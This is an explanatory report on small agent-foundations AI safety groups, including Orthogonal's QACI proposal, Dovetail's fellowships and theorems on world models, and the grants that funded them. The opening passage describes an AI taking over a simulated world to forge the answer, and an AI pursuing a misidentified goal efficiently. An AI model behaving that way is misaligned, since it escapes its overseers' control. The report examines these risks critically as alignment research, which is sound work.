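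The person would know the situation was hypothetical, because the real file contains only noise. In the dialogue, one character worries that knowing this would drive the person mad. Another replies that some people understand the idea well enough to carry on and do the right thing, and claims to be one of them.

The list of open problems at the end of the dialogue includes a greater danger. During one of the imagined weeks, someone might launch a dangerous AI, which could take over that version of the world and write the answer itself. More rounds mean more chances of this, and sending the notes to parallel rounds would not help much if the AI could produce answers that looked genuine. Leake had no solution and asked readers for one.

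### Could any AI compute it or pursue it?

Taken literally, the formula requires a simulation of the whole history of the universe, and many others. Leake replies that an AI can estimate a result without calculating it. The dialogue's example is whether a boy in a room is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. A mathematician could define the correct answer by starting at the Big Bang and calculating forward to the room, but anyone can make a good guess without that calculation. An AI could also collect evidence or ask people.

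*The formal goal is a pointer* adds that a very capable AI would learn a great deal about human values anyway, as part of learning about the world, so the formula only has to identify those values among everything else the AI knows. If the formula does this, the AI will recognise what it leads to and find a quicker way to work it out, but if the formula identifies something else, the AI will pursue that just as efficiently.

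This is a good reply to the claim that QACI must fail because it is impossible to compute. It is less reassuring about an AI that is still learning, which might act before its estimates were good enough. The same commenter pointed out that such an AI could cause a catastrophe while still being confident enough to do useful things. The essay's writer had no worked-out solution, but suggested adapting the Hippocratic principle, an idea for limiting the harm an AI does, as judged by its users' standards.

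The larger gap is in building the AI. QACI is a goal for an AI that tries only to give the highest-scoring answer to a mathematical problem. Developers train today's systems on examples and feedback, and have no reliable way to give them an arbitrary formula as a goal. Until somebody finds a way to do this, even a perfect formula would be useless.

Leake made the second task easier by asking only for the "one-shot AI" described in the dialogue, which chooses a single action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then halts. This AI has no built-in concern for the real world, so its makers must isolate it well enough that its answer is its only way to affect anything. But Leake expected the action to be building and launching a second, better AI, which would have to operate safely in the world. The first AI would therefore have to solve many of the hardest problems correctly without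 any test.

A commenter on the dialogue thought the first AI would probably need to be strongly superintelligent for any of this to work. The commenter preferred a design that was useful at a modest level, so that people could increase its capability gradually and stop when it was good enough. Orthogonal replied to a similar comment that a weaker AI could score actions in the same way to produce something more modest, such as written advice on how to make the world safer. Even the weaker AI would have to pursue the formula faithfully.

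Leake and Orthogonal published little about how to make an AI pursue any chosen goal, partly on purpose. Such a method would work for bad goals too, and Leake believed that publishing one would quickly lead to disaster. In the dialogue, people with ideas on the subject are told to get in touch privately.

### A cautious publisher

In the announcement, Leake had promised "significant caution" about research that could help others build dangerous AI. Orthogonal's posts would be unlisted by default, so only people with the link could find them. The version of the text on its donation page has "locked" instead of "unlisted". Leake also cited the policy of Conjecture, an AI company, as a sensible model for sharing within the group.

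Leake's profile page includes a suggested exception for people who learn a dangerous idea from a colleague. They would be free to discuss it if they already knew it or later discovered it themselves. Ideally, someone who would have discovered it a week later would have to keep quiet for only that week.

The dialogue and the formalisation were public, but the dialogue marks some topics as "do not publish", including how to turn the one-shot AI into one that keeps acting. Leake later unlisted some earlier posts. This caution follows from Leake's view of the risks, but it was a disadvantage for a group that needed money and staff, because donors and possible recruits could not judge unpublished or unlisted work.

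### Who worked there, and is it still active?

Leake and Persson are the only researchers named on Orthogonal's main posts, which someone with the username mesaoptimizer helped put together. The announcement mentioned several people who planned to work full time, but there is little public record of them. Leake called the group a nonprofit based in Europe, but Leake's donation page for Orthogonal lists Ashgro, an American fiscal sponsor, as its host. Orthogonal was therefore probably a project of Ashgro rather than a separate charity.

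The fellowship depended on funding, and there is no sign that it ever took place. In March 2026, almost three years after the announcement, the donation page still described it as a plan. The page also still forecast significant progress within months to years.

The main account of QACI dates from 2023. Leake then worked on QACI 2, which was simpler because it identified the user as whoever was interacting with the AI's computer and so didn't need the random file. Leake came to think ESP had superseded it. The 2024 post on ESP is the latest dated research by anyone known to have worked at Orthogonal.

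Orthogonal has most likely been inactive since 2024, though it has not announced that it has closed. Leake has not announced a new employer or project, and in March 2026 was still listed in a profile as "co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal". An old profile and donation page are weak evidence that the organisation is still active. In undated comments, Leake has recommended giving money to groups that try to slow down AI, such as PauseAI.

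## How did Dovetail grow from one grant into a research group?

Alex Altair first led a team of volunteers, then paid a few people from a grant that the Long-Term Future Fund had sent to his own bank account. He named the group Dovetail along the way. Orthogonal, by contrast, announced plans for staff and a fellowship before it had the money for either.

Altair is a former MIRI fellow and MATS scholar who dropped out of college twice, according to Dovetail's *Contributors* page. In his mid-thirties, after working at several companies, he judged his mathematics to be at about the level of a second-year graduate student.

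In early 2024 he led a team of six at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out a research project for a few months. The team spent a few hours a week on a question Wentworth had posed two years earlier: under what conditions must something that behaves like an agent also be built like one? *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) explains the question.

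The obvious counterexample is a lookup table. A chess player could in principle be a giant list of good moves, one for every position, with no goal, search or model of the opponent. But such lists quickly become absurdly large. A table covering every combination of 10 yes-or-no observations has 1,024 rows, and one for 100 observations has more than 10³⁰. A short program cannot store that many separate answers, so if it responds well in all those situations, it must be computing them somehow, and perhaps one can prove something about how.

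People who worry about AI often argue informally that most systems able to pass a certain kind of training would have a particular structure, so the training is likely to produce that structure. Altair thought these arguments were good, but that someone eventually had to turn them into real counting arguments with proofs. The team's project was a first attempt to set up the definitions.

### The first fellowship

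In September 2024, Altair advertised for someone to join him in a post titled *Work with me on agent foundations*. He called himself an independent researcher and had no office to offer. The baseline was 20 hours a week for three months, but nearly everything was negotiable, and a sufficiently senior applicant could have become his adviser. Applicants who passed two interviews were paid to spend a few hours writing a research proposal, then had a third interview.

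Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and a collaborator from AI Safety Camp became the fourth fellow. The collaborator was almost certainly Alfred Harwood, who has a doctorate in physics from University College London and joined the camp in January 2024. The other three were students at the University of São Paulo, Harvard and Imperial College London.

Altair wrote in his early 2025 *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that some applicants were already committed to agent foundations and the rest were applying for anything vaguely related to AI. He rejected some applicants because they knew too little mathematics and others because they were too advanced for him to help.

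He said he wanted the group to be defined by a research agenda rather than by a specific set of people. There were far more problems than he could ever work on himself, and although he wanted a say in which ones were funded, he did not think he should be the visible focus. So he named the group Dovetail, paid for a logo and a website, and set out the agenda there as a wiki.

He wrote that he would keep taking steps towards making Dovetail "an actual org", by which he mainly meant having enough money to employ people full time for at least a year.

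### Why were there no papers?

The fellows spent most of the three months getting up to speed, just as the team at AI Safety Camp had. Altair concluded that it takes about three months to prepare someone for this research, and extended the fellowship by several months.

By then the fellows had written four explanatory posts, two posts with small original results, and two with ideas they had not yet formalised. Much of this writing was about old theorems that seem to show agents contain models. Dovetail's *Our Writings* lists guides to the good regulator theorem and to the internal model principle, a result from control theory that people often summarise as "a feedback controller must contain a model of its environment".

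*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* criticises the original 1970 paper for making misleading claims and never clearly stating what it proves. Richens and colleagues, whose own theorem came out a few months after Altair's report, are blunter. In their reading, the old theorem shows only that a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each situation in a fixed way, which the theorem then counts as a model. For example, if the temperature in a house is steadiest with the windows shut, a regulator that keeps them shut in all weathers would count as a model of the weather, even though it has no information about the weather. One of Dovetail's early results extends the theorem to regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment, but this does not answer their objection.

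The fellows also explained an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, showing that agents that keep performing well when their environment changes must have learned what causes what. An agent can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment without knowing this. For example, if two lamps always light together, an agent can plan well knowing only that. If somebody might unplug one of them, the agent also needs to know which lamp triggers the other.

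Altair's main explanation for the lack of papers was that the group had no results worth publishing yet. Comparable programmes produce papers in three months, but he thought most of those projects were experimental. An experimental team can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write up the result even if it is unexpected. Other short projects are led by someone, such as a professor with a laboratory, who has smaller problems ready to hand out.

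He also blamed himself in part. Other people had achieved similar results in three months, and he had encouraged the fellows to write explanations, which left them less time for new research. He defended this by arguing that explaining a paper shows people what they haven't understood, and that most research is badly explained. But he was open to the argument that aiming for papers would have led to more results. He also wrote that he had not produced a result himself in three years of research.

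Another reason is that the four fellows had done very little research. They worked about 1,000 hours in total, roughly half a year of full-time work for one person, and spent most of that time learning, so a paper would have been surprising.

Those hours were also spread over four projects. Altair had let the fellows choose what interested them most, and found that he could not keep up with the technical detail of all four projects, even those he had suggested himself. The fellows collaborated less than they might have, although they did start reading papers and textbooks together unprompted. He later thought some of them would have been just as happy with a different project that overlapped with someone else's. He also wished he had asked them to present their work to each other a few weeks in, because the weekly meetings did not go into enough detail for them to follow each other's projects.

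### Harwood joins as co-lead

Later in 2025 Dovetail won a grant from ARIA, the British agency that also funds Kosoy's team. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page lists Dovetail's project under Harwood's name, as one of 15 small projects. By then Harwood and Altair led the group together, from Britain and the San Francisco Bay Area.

In its advertisement for the next fellowship, Dovetail (2025) planned a team of four to six people besides the two leaders. The fellows would work at least half time for ten weeks, and some could then stay for a year. Applicants could range from keen undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers.

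The advertisement allowed six weeks for getting up to speed, half the time Altair had reported a few months before. This may have meant reaching a lower standard, since the advertisement referred to getting a sense of how the ideas relate to the research problems. But a fellow who left after ten weeks would still have had only a month for research, so the option to stay for a year was the more important change.

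The list of suggested projects also still included three of the five from 2024, among them a guide to a theorem about the complexity of dynamical systems and a review of how utility functions differ from the rewards used in reinforcement learning. A more promising new suggestion built on a theorem about world models that Richens and colleagues had just published. Dovetail asked for a more plausible set of goals that would give the same result.

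Santiago Cifuentes became a fellow in November 2025 and finished a paper on this theorem about three months later, on 4 February 2026. Altair had thought people needed that long just to catch up. Cifuentes had the advantage of starting from a theorem with exact definitions and a short list of obviously unrealistic assumptions, while most problems in agent foundations have neither.

### An agent that flips coins

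In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, an agent chooses whether to aim for more than *k* successes or at most *k* in repeated attempts at an action. The value of *k* at which its choice switches shows the action's chance of success. The agent's own success rate may fall short of the best possible by a fraction *δ*. The proof also requires every state of the world to be reachable from every other, because the agent must return to the same state for each attempt.

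Planning means working out how to act from a model of the world and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out the goal from a model and somebody's behaviour. The theorem covers the remaining case, working out the model from the behaviour and the goals.

It also has a variant that could matter more for safety. If the agent is competent only by the standard of its own beliefs, which may be wrong, the same questions reveal those beliefs instead of the truth. Someone could use this to learn what an AI system expects its actions to do without looking inside it.

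Cifuentes first drops the assumption that the agent never acts at random. One might think that a robot could hide its ignorance by flipping a coin between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*". Exactly one of the two will happen, so the coin-flipping robot succeeds half the time. If the likelier outcome has a probability of *F*, the best possible robot succeeds with probability *F*, and the coin-flipper still counts as competent if

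$$\tfrac12 \ge (1-\delta)F$$

When *δ* is 0.1, this holds only if *F* is below about 0.56. If one outcome is likelier than that, a competent robot has to choose it more often than not, and an observer who can see how often the robot makes each choice can still find where its preference flips. The theorem requires *δ* to be less than one half because, at one half, flipping a coin is always good enough and an observer can learn nothing from the robot's choices.

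For *n* attempts, the error is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For an action that works 70% of the time, with 100 attempts, the error is at most about 0.07 if *δ* is 0.1, 0.11 if it is 0.4, and 0.16 if it is 0.49. These limits are cautious. When *δ* is 0.4, calculating the probabilities directly shows that the estimate must lie between 0.65 and 0.73.

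Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime. A fast randomised test relies on fairly simple arithmetic, while the best-known efficient test without randomness depends on much deeper mathematics. Similarly, an agent that randomises does not need to know its world as precisely.

### An agent that cannot see

The second extension covers agents that see only part of their world, or none of it. For example, every place seems the same to a blindfolded robot, but according to the theorem, if the robot is competent, its choices still reveal how slippery the floor is.

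This works because the goals have no deadline. A blindfolded robot that moves at random will eventually give the right command in the right place a hundred times. Whether each attempt succeeds depends only on the floor, so the robot is as likely to get more than *k* successes as one that can see. It needs skill only for its first move, which commits it to "at most *k*" or "more than *k*".

Cifuentes admits the result is somewhat counterintuitive. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so the robot can achieve one without knowing it. If they referred only to what the robot observes, a completely blind robot could do as well as possible without knowing anything about the floor. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world one could recover in that case. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since stumbling about would no longer be the best strategy.

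The extension is less informative about real agents with limited senses than it first appears. A blindfolded robot cannot find out how slippery the floor is by trying, because it never learns what happened. It could pass the test only if its designers or earlier training had given it that information. A robot that sees most of its surroundings is more realistic, but it would usually be judged on goals whose outcome it can observe, and the theorem does not cover those goals.

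### Simpler goals

The goals in the original proof are enormous when written out. For example, getting exactly 50 successes in 100 attempts means achieving any one of about 10²⁹ chains of successes and failures, one for each possible order. Cifuentes replaces these with goals that offer a choice between two chains, such as *r* successes in a row or *s* failures in a row.

If an action succeeds with probability *P*, a perfect agent choosing between *r* successes in a row and *s* failures in a row chooses the successes whenever *P*ʳ is greater than (1 − *P*)ˢ. Suppose an observer sees that the agent prefers 33 successes in a row to 10 failures in a row, but prefers the 10 failures to 34 successes. Only a probability between about 0.697 and 0.701 fits both choices. By varying *r* and *s*, the observer can make the estimate as precise as necessary.

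The clearest gains in the new version are that each goal is far simpler and that the estimate improves faster with more attempts. Ignoring constants, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 reduces the original limit on the error tenfold and the new one about fiftyfold. Cifuentes also presents the result as a huge reduction in the number of goals an agent must be good at, but Richens and colleagues had already noted that their proof uses only *n* of the goals they assume. The new version covers only agents that do not randomise.

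It does not quite provide the more plausible goals that Dovetail had asked for. In the example, 33 successes in a row and 10 failures in a row each have a chance of less than one in 100,000. Competence is defined by comparison with the best possible agent, so an agent is judged on making the right choice even when both options are almost certain to fail. Training would hardly ever reward an agent for choosing correctly in such cases, and a system could be very capable in practice and still choose badly between two such unlikely outcomes.

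Real agents may not need to meet the conditions exactly. Richens and colleagues tested trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the estimates still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at roughly the rate the theorem predicts. Nobody has reported a similar experiment for Cifuentes's extensions.

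The paper has received a little attention outside agent foundations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), on language models that simulate the environments in which AI agents act, cites it. But most people who build world models use the term differently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term can refer to video generators, learned simulators or models that predict what an agent will see and do. It adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model, which is the sense the theorem makes exact.

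### The other fellows of that winter

The cohort finished with public talks, listed in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*. Cifuentes spoke first, on 31 January 2026. Léo Cymbalista followed with an introduction to computational mechanics, the study of how much of a process's past you need to remember to predict its future. In February Winter Cross spoke on "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", a title close to Altair's original question about behaviour and structure. Margot Stakenborg spoke on world models, and Guillermo Martin on the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. Martin's subject was close to that of a review that had been on Dovetail's list since 2024.

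Again, much of this explained existing work, but unlike in the first cohort, several people were now working on related questions. By 2026 Dovetail described world models as a running theme of its research. It also planned to bring five or six people together in London for a week in March to get to know each other and exchange ideas. In his retrospective, Altair had said he wanted more of both.

### Has anyone done the Lean proofs?

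In early 2025 Altair tried to hire contractors to write out the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He received plenty of interest, but soon decided that the work would cost far more than it was worth. He still wanted it done and invited readers to persuade him that someone could do it at a reasonable price.

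There is no sign that anyone has since completed either proof in Lean, but Dovetail did return to the idea. Its *Lean Proof Contractor* advertisement, which was online in May 2026, offers three months of work translating published papers and the group's own conjectures into Lean, teaching members to use it, and connecting them with AI tools that search for proofs. When the advertisement was written, the group had done only "a small amount of playing around with Lean".

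By then AI had probably removed much of the cost. One project Dovetail had offered in 2025 was a problem posed by Wentworth and David Lorell about natural latents, which are summaries of what different parts of a system have in common. The problem is roughly whether a summary that involves some randomness can always be replaced by one calculated exactly from the data. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* reports that an AI system has since proved what appears to be the same conjecture in Lean, though the proof is too messy for its human sponsor to write out in prose.

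One reader of that proof warned that an AI system can easily prove something slightly different from what its user intended. The reader had already written the conjecture in Lean independently, and the proof worked for that version too with small changes. The same problem would arise with the good regulator theorem. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but critics mostly object to the definitions themselves, and a computer cannot check whether "model" means anything useful.

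### What is Dovetail now?

Dovetail calls itself a research organisation in its *Operations Contractor* advertisement for someone to arrange the London retreat. It had become one in the everyday sense, with two leaders, about half a dozen researchers, regular fellowships and money to hire contractors.

Dovetail is most likely a research group that depends on its grant, with no legal entity of its own. There is no sign that it has registered as a company or charity, and its job advertisements do not name the company, charity or fiscal sponsor that would employ people. Dovetail is on ARIA's list, but the list also includes people with no institution beside their names, so being on it does not show that Dovetail is a legal entity.

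The group recruited again in spring 2026, and the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) forwarded the advertisement to its members in April. Dovetail (2026) wanted another four to six people, this time only from Britain, and replaced some of the vague suggestions with one-page descriptions of exact mathematical problems. The fellowship lasted ten weeks, and the funder required it to finish by mid-August. Dovetail had offered some fellows a full year in the previous advertisement, but this time it promised an extension only if there was money for it.

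ARIA still listed the project as active in June. No results from the summer fellows have appeared, and Dovetail has not announced whether any of them stayed on after August.

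## Who paid, and what did a researcher cost?

Most of the known money for these groups came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. He gave it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, where outside evaluators advised on how to divide it. He also donated to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported Kosoy, Manheim and Altair at different times. Aligned AI raised its money from angel investors, and by 2025 Dovetail depended on ARIA, the British research agency.

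### How the funders choose

The Long-Term Future Fund accepts applications all year and makes many small grants to people outside large institutions. Its managers work part time, and some also do AI safety research. In late 2024, the fund explained that most large funders give at least several hundred thousand dollars at a time. The fund was therefore the obvious place for many researchers to apply, and sometimes the only one. A typical stipend was about $100,000 a year.

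These grants became much harder to get. Over 16 months, the fund made 327 grants worth $12.2 million, with an acceptance rate of 37.4% (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, payout report *April 2023*). Over the next 11 months, it made 141 grants worth $5.4 million, and the rate fell to 19.3% (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). The average grant barely changed, from about $37,000 to $38,000, so the fund dealt with having less money mainly by rejecting more applicants.

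In each round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, several evaluators, called recommenders, read the applications and estimate how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant. For a group of two, the first $200,000 might keep both people employed and the next $200,000 might matter much less. A computer program then lets the recommenders take turns giving out money according to these estimates (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They discuss the results and revise their estimates before the final calculation. Tallinn decides how much influence each recommender has and can adjust the final amounts.

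The method favours applicants that excite at least one recommender over those that all the recommenders mildly like. This probably helps mathematical research, because few recommenders can judge it and convincing one of them may be enough.

Lightspeed Grants used a similar method in 2023, with about five evaluators of its own and Tallinn as its main donor. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, organised it. Lightspeed Grants said that an application should take one or two hours and that applicants would hear back within 60 days, or 14 if urgent. Individuals could apply without a charity, and a fiscal sponsor was available if they needed one.

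If four Lightspeed evaluators each gave the same group $1,000, the group received only $1,000, and each evaluator got $750 back to spend on something else. The program repeated this until there was almost nothing left to refund. This prevented evaluators from paying for the same thing twice or holding back in the hope that somebody else would pay.

Both programmes also let trusted individuals make speculation grants before the evaluators had finished. In 2023 the evaluators recommended $493,000 for Orthogonal, but it stood to receive $713,000 according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's final figures. A $275,000 speculation grant had replaced the last $55,000 of the recommendation.

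ARIA's programme directors choose a subject and invite proposals on it, so a theory group has to show how its mathematics fits the programme. On Manifund, donors browse public appeals and choose which to fund. The Long-Term Future Fund points out that no donor there has to look at any particular appeal, and that applicants cannot keep sensitive details private.

### The known grants

The table leaves out personal grants to Kosoy, whose amounts are unclear. A dash means that the size of a grant is unknown.

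| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2024 | ALTER | EA Funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund | Over $150,000 | Included start-up costs and Manheim's first salary |
| First half of 2022 | ALTER | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $400,000 | General support |
| 2022 | ALTER | FTX Future Fund | $320,000, mostly returned | Operations, policy work and conferences |
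| 2023 | Project for Kosoy's agenda, through Ashgro | Donor lottery | – | A researcher |
| 2023 | ALTER | Lightspeed Grants | $316,900 | Kosoy's agenda |
| 2023 | ALTER | Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to ALTER | $23,000 | General expenses first, then theory |
| 2023 | Orthogonal, through Ashgro | Lightspeed Grants and a speculation grant | $713,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Altair | Long-Term Future Fund | $60,000 | First Dovetail fellowship |
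| 2024 | Kosoy's team, through Ashgro | ARIA | – | Safeguarded AI |
| 2025 | Dovetail | ARIA | – | More researchers |
| 2025 | CORAL, through Ashgro | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $140,000 | General support |
| 2025 | ALTER | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $82,000, including $22,000 that ALTER had to match | General support |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) announced $400,000 for ALTER for the first half of 2022. An earlier version of the EA Forum's entry gave the same figure. The entry now gives $423,000 "as of July 2022", but the additional $23,000 is from 2023, when ALTER won $339,900 in two overlapping grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists all $339,900 under Lightspeed, while ALTER counts $316,900 as Lightspeed's and $23,000 as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's.

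The disagreement doesn't affect the combined total for 2022 and 2023, which is $739,900. Adding $339,900 to $423,000 would count the $23,000 twice.

Tallinn's two programmes account for about $1.7 million of the $2.2 million in the table, or roughly three quarters. His true share may be lower, because the table has no amounts for ARIA. But some of the Long-Term Future Fund's money was also his, since his programmes recommended about $760,000 for it in 2023. Applying to all three funders therefore gave a researcher less protection against Tallinn losing interest than applying to three independent funders would have.

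### What happened to the FTX money?

ALTER had already lost one big donor, the FTX Future Fund, which was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In June 2022, ALTER announced two grants from the fund. One covered most of its operations for 18 months, along with policy work and conferences. The other paid for a researcher on Kosoy's agenda and came through a scheme that let chosen outsiders recommend grants. It is unclear whether the $320,000 reported on the EA Forum includes this second grant.

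FTX went bankrupt that November. The people managing a bankrupt company's assets can try to recover its recent gifts and use them to repay creditors. FTX's donation was already in ALTER's account and was about as large as its annual budget. Manheim told eJewishPhilanthropy that he assumed ALTER would have to return the money and was already treating it as a loss.

The $400,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund probably kept ALTER going. Before the bankruptcy, ALTER had planned to use it for more conferences and as a reserve that would let it expand. Afterwards, it reported a smaller reserve and revised its plans, but it still funded a prize for work on Kosoy's agenda.

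By the end of 2023, ALTER had settled with FTX's bankruptcy managers and returned everything it had not spent. The settlement excluded roughly a third of the initial grant, which ALTER had spent or committed before the bankruptcy. If the initial grant was the full $320,000, ALTER kept about $107,000 and returned about $213,000.

A donor lottery replaced the theory researcher's funding. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and draw one person at random to decide where the whole pool goes. Someone who puts $5,000 into a pool of $100,000 has a 5% chance of directing all of it. On average, each person still directs as much money as they put in. Few donors would spend weeks investigating an unusual project like infra-Bayesianism before giving $5,000, but the winner has good reason to because they direct the whole pool.

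In mid-2023, ALTER (2023) reported a promise of money from the lottery to pay for a researcher. The American project at Ashgro took over this money and used it to hire Szucs. ALTER then won the $316,900 from Lightspeed, restricted to learning theory, and considered passing some of it to the Ashgro project for work outside Israel.

So Kosoy's agenda recovered from the loss of FTX's money better than the rest of ALTER did. At the end of 2023, ALTER had enough money to cover its core operations for another year, but none for additional projects outside learning theory.

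### What did a year of research cost?

Altair paid his first fellows $25 an hour. By mid-February 2025, four of them had earned about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work. They had worked less than he expected, so he had enough of the $60,000 grant left to extend the fellowship. He also used the grant to pay for other services.

The $24,000 does not include Altair's own work. The Long-Term Future Fund had told him he could use the whole grant as salary, and he declared it as income to the American tax authorities. He wasn't sure how much of it to call his salary, because he had spent some of his own money on a future fellow before the grant arrived. He also started a page on Patreon, a site for regular donations, but asked people whose income already came from AI safety not to give, because the field would lose part of the money to taxes and fees.

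The table converts the known rates into the cost of one full-time year, assuming 2,080 hours of paid work and $1.30 to the pound.

| | Published figure | One full-time year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail, 2024–25 | $25 an hour | $52,000 | Wages |
| Dovetail, 2025 | £36,000 a year | $47,000 | Wages |
| Dovetail, 2026 | £30 an hour, or £62,400 a year | $81,000 | Wages |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2024 | Typical stipend | $100,000 | The researcher's income before tax |
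| CORAL, about 2025 | $400,000 for a team of two | $200,000 | Salaries and all other spending |

CORAL's figure comes from Kosoy, who wrote that the group had spent about $400,000 in the past year. That total includes money that funders gave her personally. If Szucs was still on the payroll for half of that year, the cost per researcher was closer to $160,000.

Kosoy and Appel did not necessarily earn four times as much as Altair's fellows. An employer pays payroll taxes, insurance, travel and accounting on top of wages, and a fiscal sponsor takes a fee. Dovetail has these costs too, but its hourly rates exclude them. Kosoy and Appel were also experienced researchers, whereas Altair's first fellows were mostly students.

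A grant of $60,000 would pay the wages of one of Altair's first fellows for almost 14 months or the typical Long-Term Future Fund stipend for about seven, but it would cover CORAL's full cost per researcher for less than four. The $140,000 that CORAL won in 2025 was enough for about four months of its spending at this rate, which helps explain why it needed so many funders.

Dovetail raised its pay by 73% between 2025 and 2026. The reason is unclear, but it may have needed to offer more because it could no longer offer the prospect of a full year's work. At the 2026 rate, a fellow who worked 40 hours a week for ten weeks would earn £12,000. The planned four to six fellows would have cost between £24,000 (four working half time) and £72,000 (six working full time). In both years, Dovetail also paid applicants £200 to write a research proposal, which it expected to take 6 to 10 hours.

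### An appeal that raised nothing

CORAL's $400,000 came from ARIA, the donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their money to Kosoy herself rather than to CORAL, so she was still living partly on individual grants even with an organisation. MIRI had parted with its own agent foundations team in 2024, but its support for Kosoy shows that it was still willing to pay for such work elsewhere.

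Kosoy disclosed these sources in a Manifund appeal for money to hire a third researcher. The money would have covered a salary, other employment costs, administration and conference travel for about a year. The appeal raised $0 and received no comments.

The appeal is undated, but it most likely dates from the second half of 2025 or early 2026. Kosoy described a team of two, herself and Appel, which fits the period after Szucs left (by mid-2025) and before Pathak appeared as a member of CORAL in October 2026. She also named the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a source of funding, and CORAL first appeared among its grants in 2025.

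CORAL's appeal on Manifund got no response, but this is only weak evidence that funders had rejected the idea, since there is no sign that any of them had studied it. Donors who saw the appeal would also have had to judge phrases such as "compositional learning theory" without a committee's help. The lack of response does show that CORAL could not count on small donors to pay for its growth.

### What the money required

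In 2025 Dovetail preferred applicants to be in Britain but did not require it. In 2026, because of ARIA's funding conditions, it accepted only people who lived in Britain and had the right to work there. Two of Altair's first fellows, who were studying in Brazil and the United States, could not have taken part in 2026 without moving. ARIA does not restrict all its projects this way. It also pays Kosoy's team, which works in Israel and the United States.

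The timetable was also tight. Dovetail accepted applications until 17 May, and the fellows had to start by 1 June to finish by mid-August. Someone who applied on the last day would have had 15 days for two interviews and a written proposal. A ten-week fellowship starting on 1 June would end on 10 August, which left almost no room for a late start or an illness.

This may be why the problems Dovetail offered that year were more precisely defined. In ten weeks, a fellow can start on a defined problem but may well spend the whole time working out what a vague one means. Dovetail said that big results in its field seem to take longer than ten weeks. ARIA's deadline therefore suited the group's recruitment and training better than its hardest research.

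In 2025, Tallinn attached a different kind of condition to some of his money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) introduced matching pledges, which he pays only if the recipient also raises money from others. Applicants who agreed to this got a boost in the evaluation. ALTER had already received $60,000 of its $82,000 as a speculation grant, and had to raise $22,000 elsewhere by 31 March 2026 to get the rest.

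The aim was to make groups less dependent on one donor. That is sensible because so much of the money came from Tallinn, but the extra fundraising is a burden for a group with only a few staff.

### Do funders still want theoretical work?

Funders seldom explain why they back a particular theory group, so their grants are the best evidence of their reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists none of the groups. Its clearest grant for agent foundations is $103,000 for the mathematician Sam Eisenstat's research.

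In 2025 the fund recommended much more money for this kind of work. Besides CORAL's $140,000, it recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat, $258,000 for Wentworth, $230,000 for Wentworth's collaborator David Lorell and $202,000 for the researcher James Payor. The Agent Foundations Field Network, a newer group, was due to get $244,000 for two projects. Together these grants come to almost $1.7 million.

That is still only about 5% of the $34.3 million that the fund recommended in the round. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), around $29 million went to AI, so agent foundations received about 6% of the AI money. The whole round was $19 million in 2024, which explains part of the increase since then, and some researchers may not have applied that year.

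More than three quarters of the theory money in 2025 went to programmes that were each led by one named researcher. Tallinn's recommenders evidently thought a theorist didn't need an organisation, though each of these researchers needed an existing charity to receive the money.

Soares and Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, were on the fund's main panel of six recommenders that year. The panel recommended about $634,000 of the theory money, even though a year earlier Soares had no longer expected agent foundations to produce significant results soon enough. The fund published only the panel's combined recommendations, so they don't show whether Soares had changed his mind.

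The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders would have given ALTER more with a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists ALTER's share of an extra $15 million as $260,000, over three times its actual grant. But ALTER worked mainly on policy by then, so this is weak evidence of demand for theory.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give out $10 million to $20 million through its main panel, with decisions due in September. ARIA was still paying for Dovetail's fellows that summer.

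## Did becoming an organisation change the research or help it last?

Kosoy, Leake and Altair set up groups to pursue questions they were already working on, and they continued with those questions afterwards. The main thing an organisation could add was more researchers. Armstrong moved from theory to experiments on trained models, but by his own account he already wanted to do so when he founded a company.

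### How much did the founders publish?

The table below counts each research paper once, in the year it first appeared, even if a journal or conference published it later. It includes Demski, who worked at MIRI until mid-2024 and founded no organisation, for comparison. His numbers come from dblp's *Abram Demski*, a page in an online bibliography of computer science. Most of the other numbers come from similar pages for Kosoy and *Stuart Armstrong*, and the table adds six papers missing from those pages. Leake and Altair have no known papers from before or after they founded their groups.

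| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
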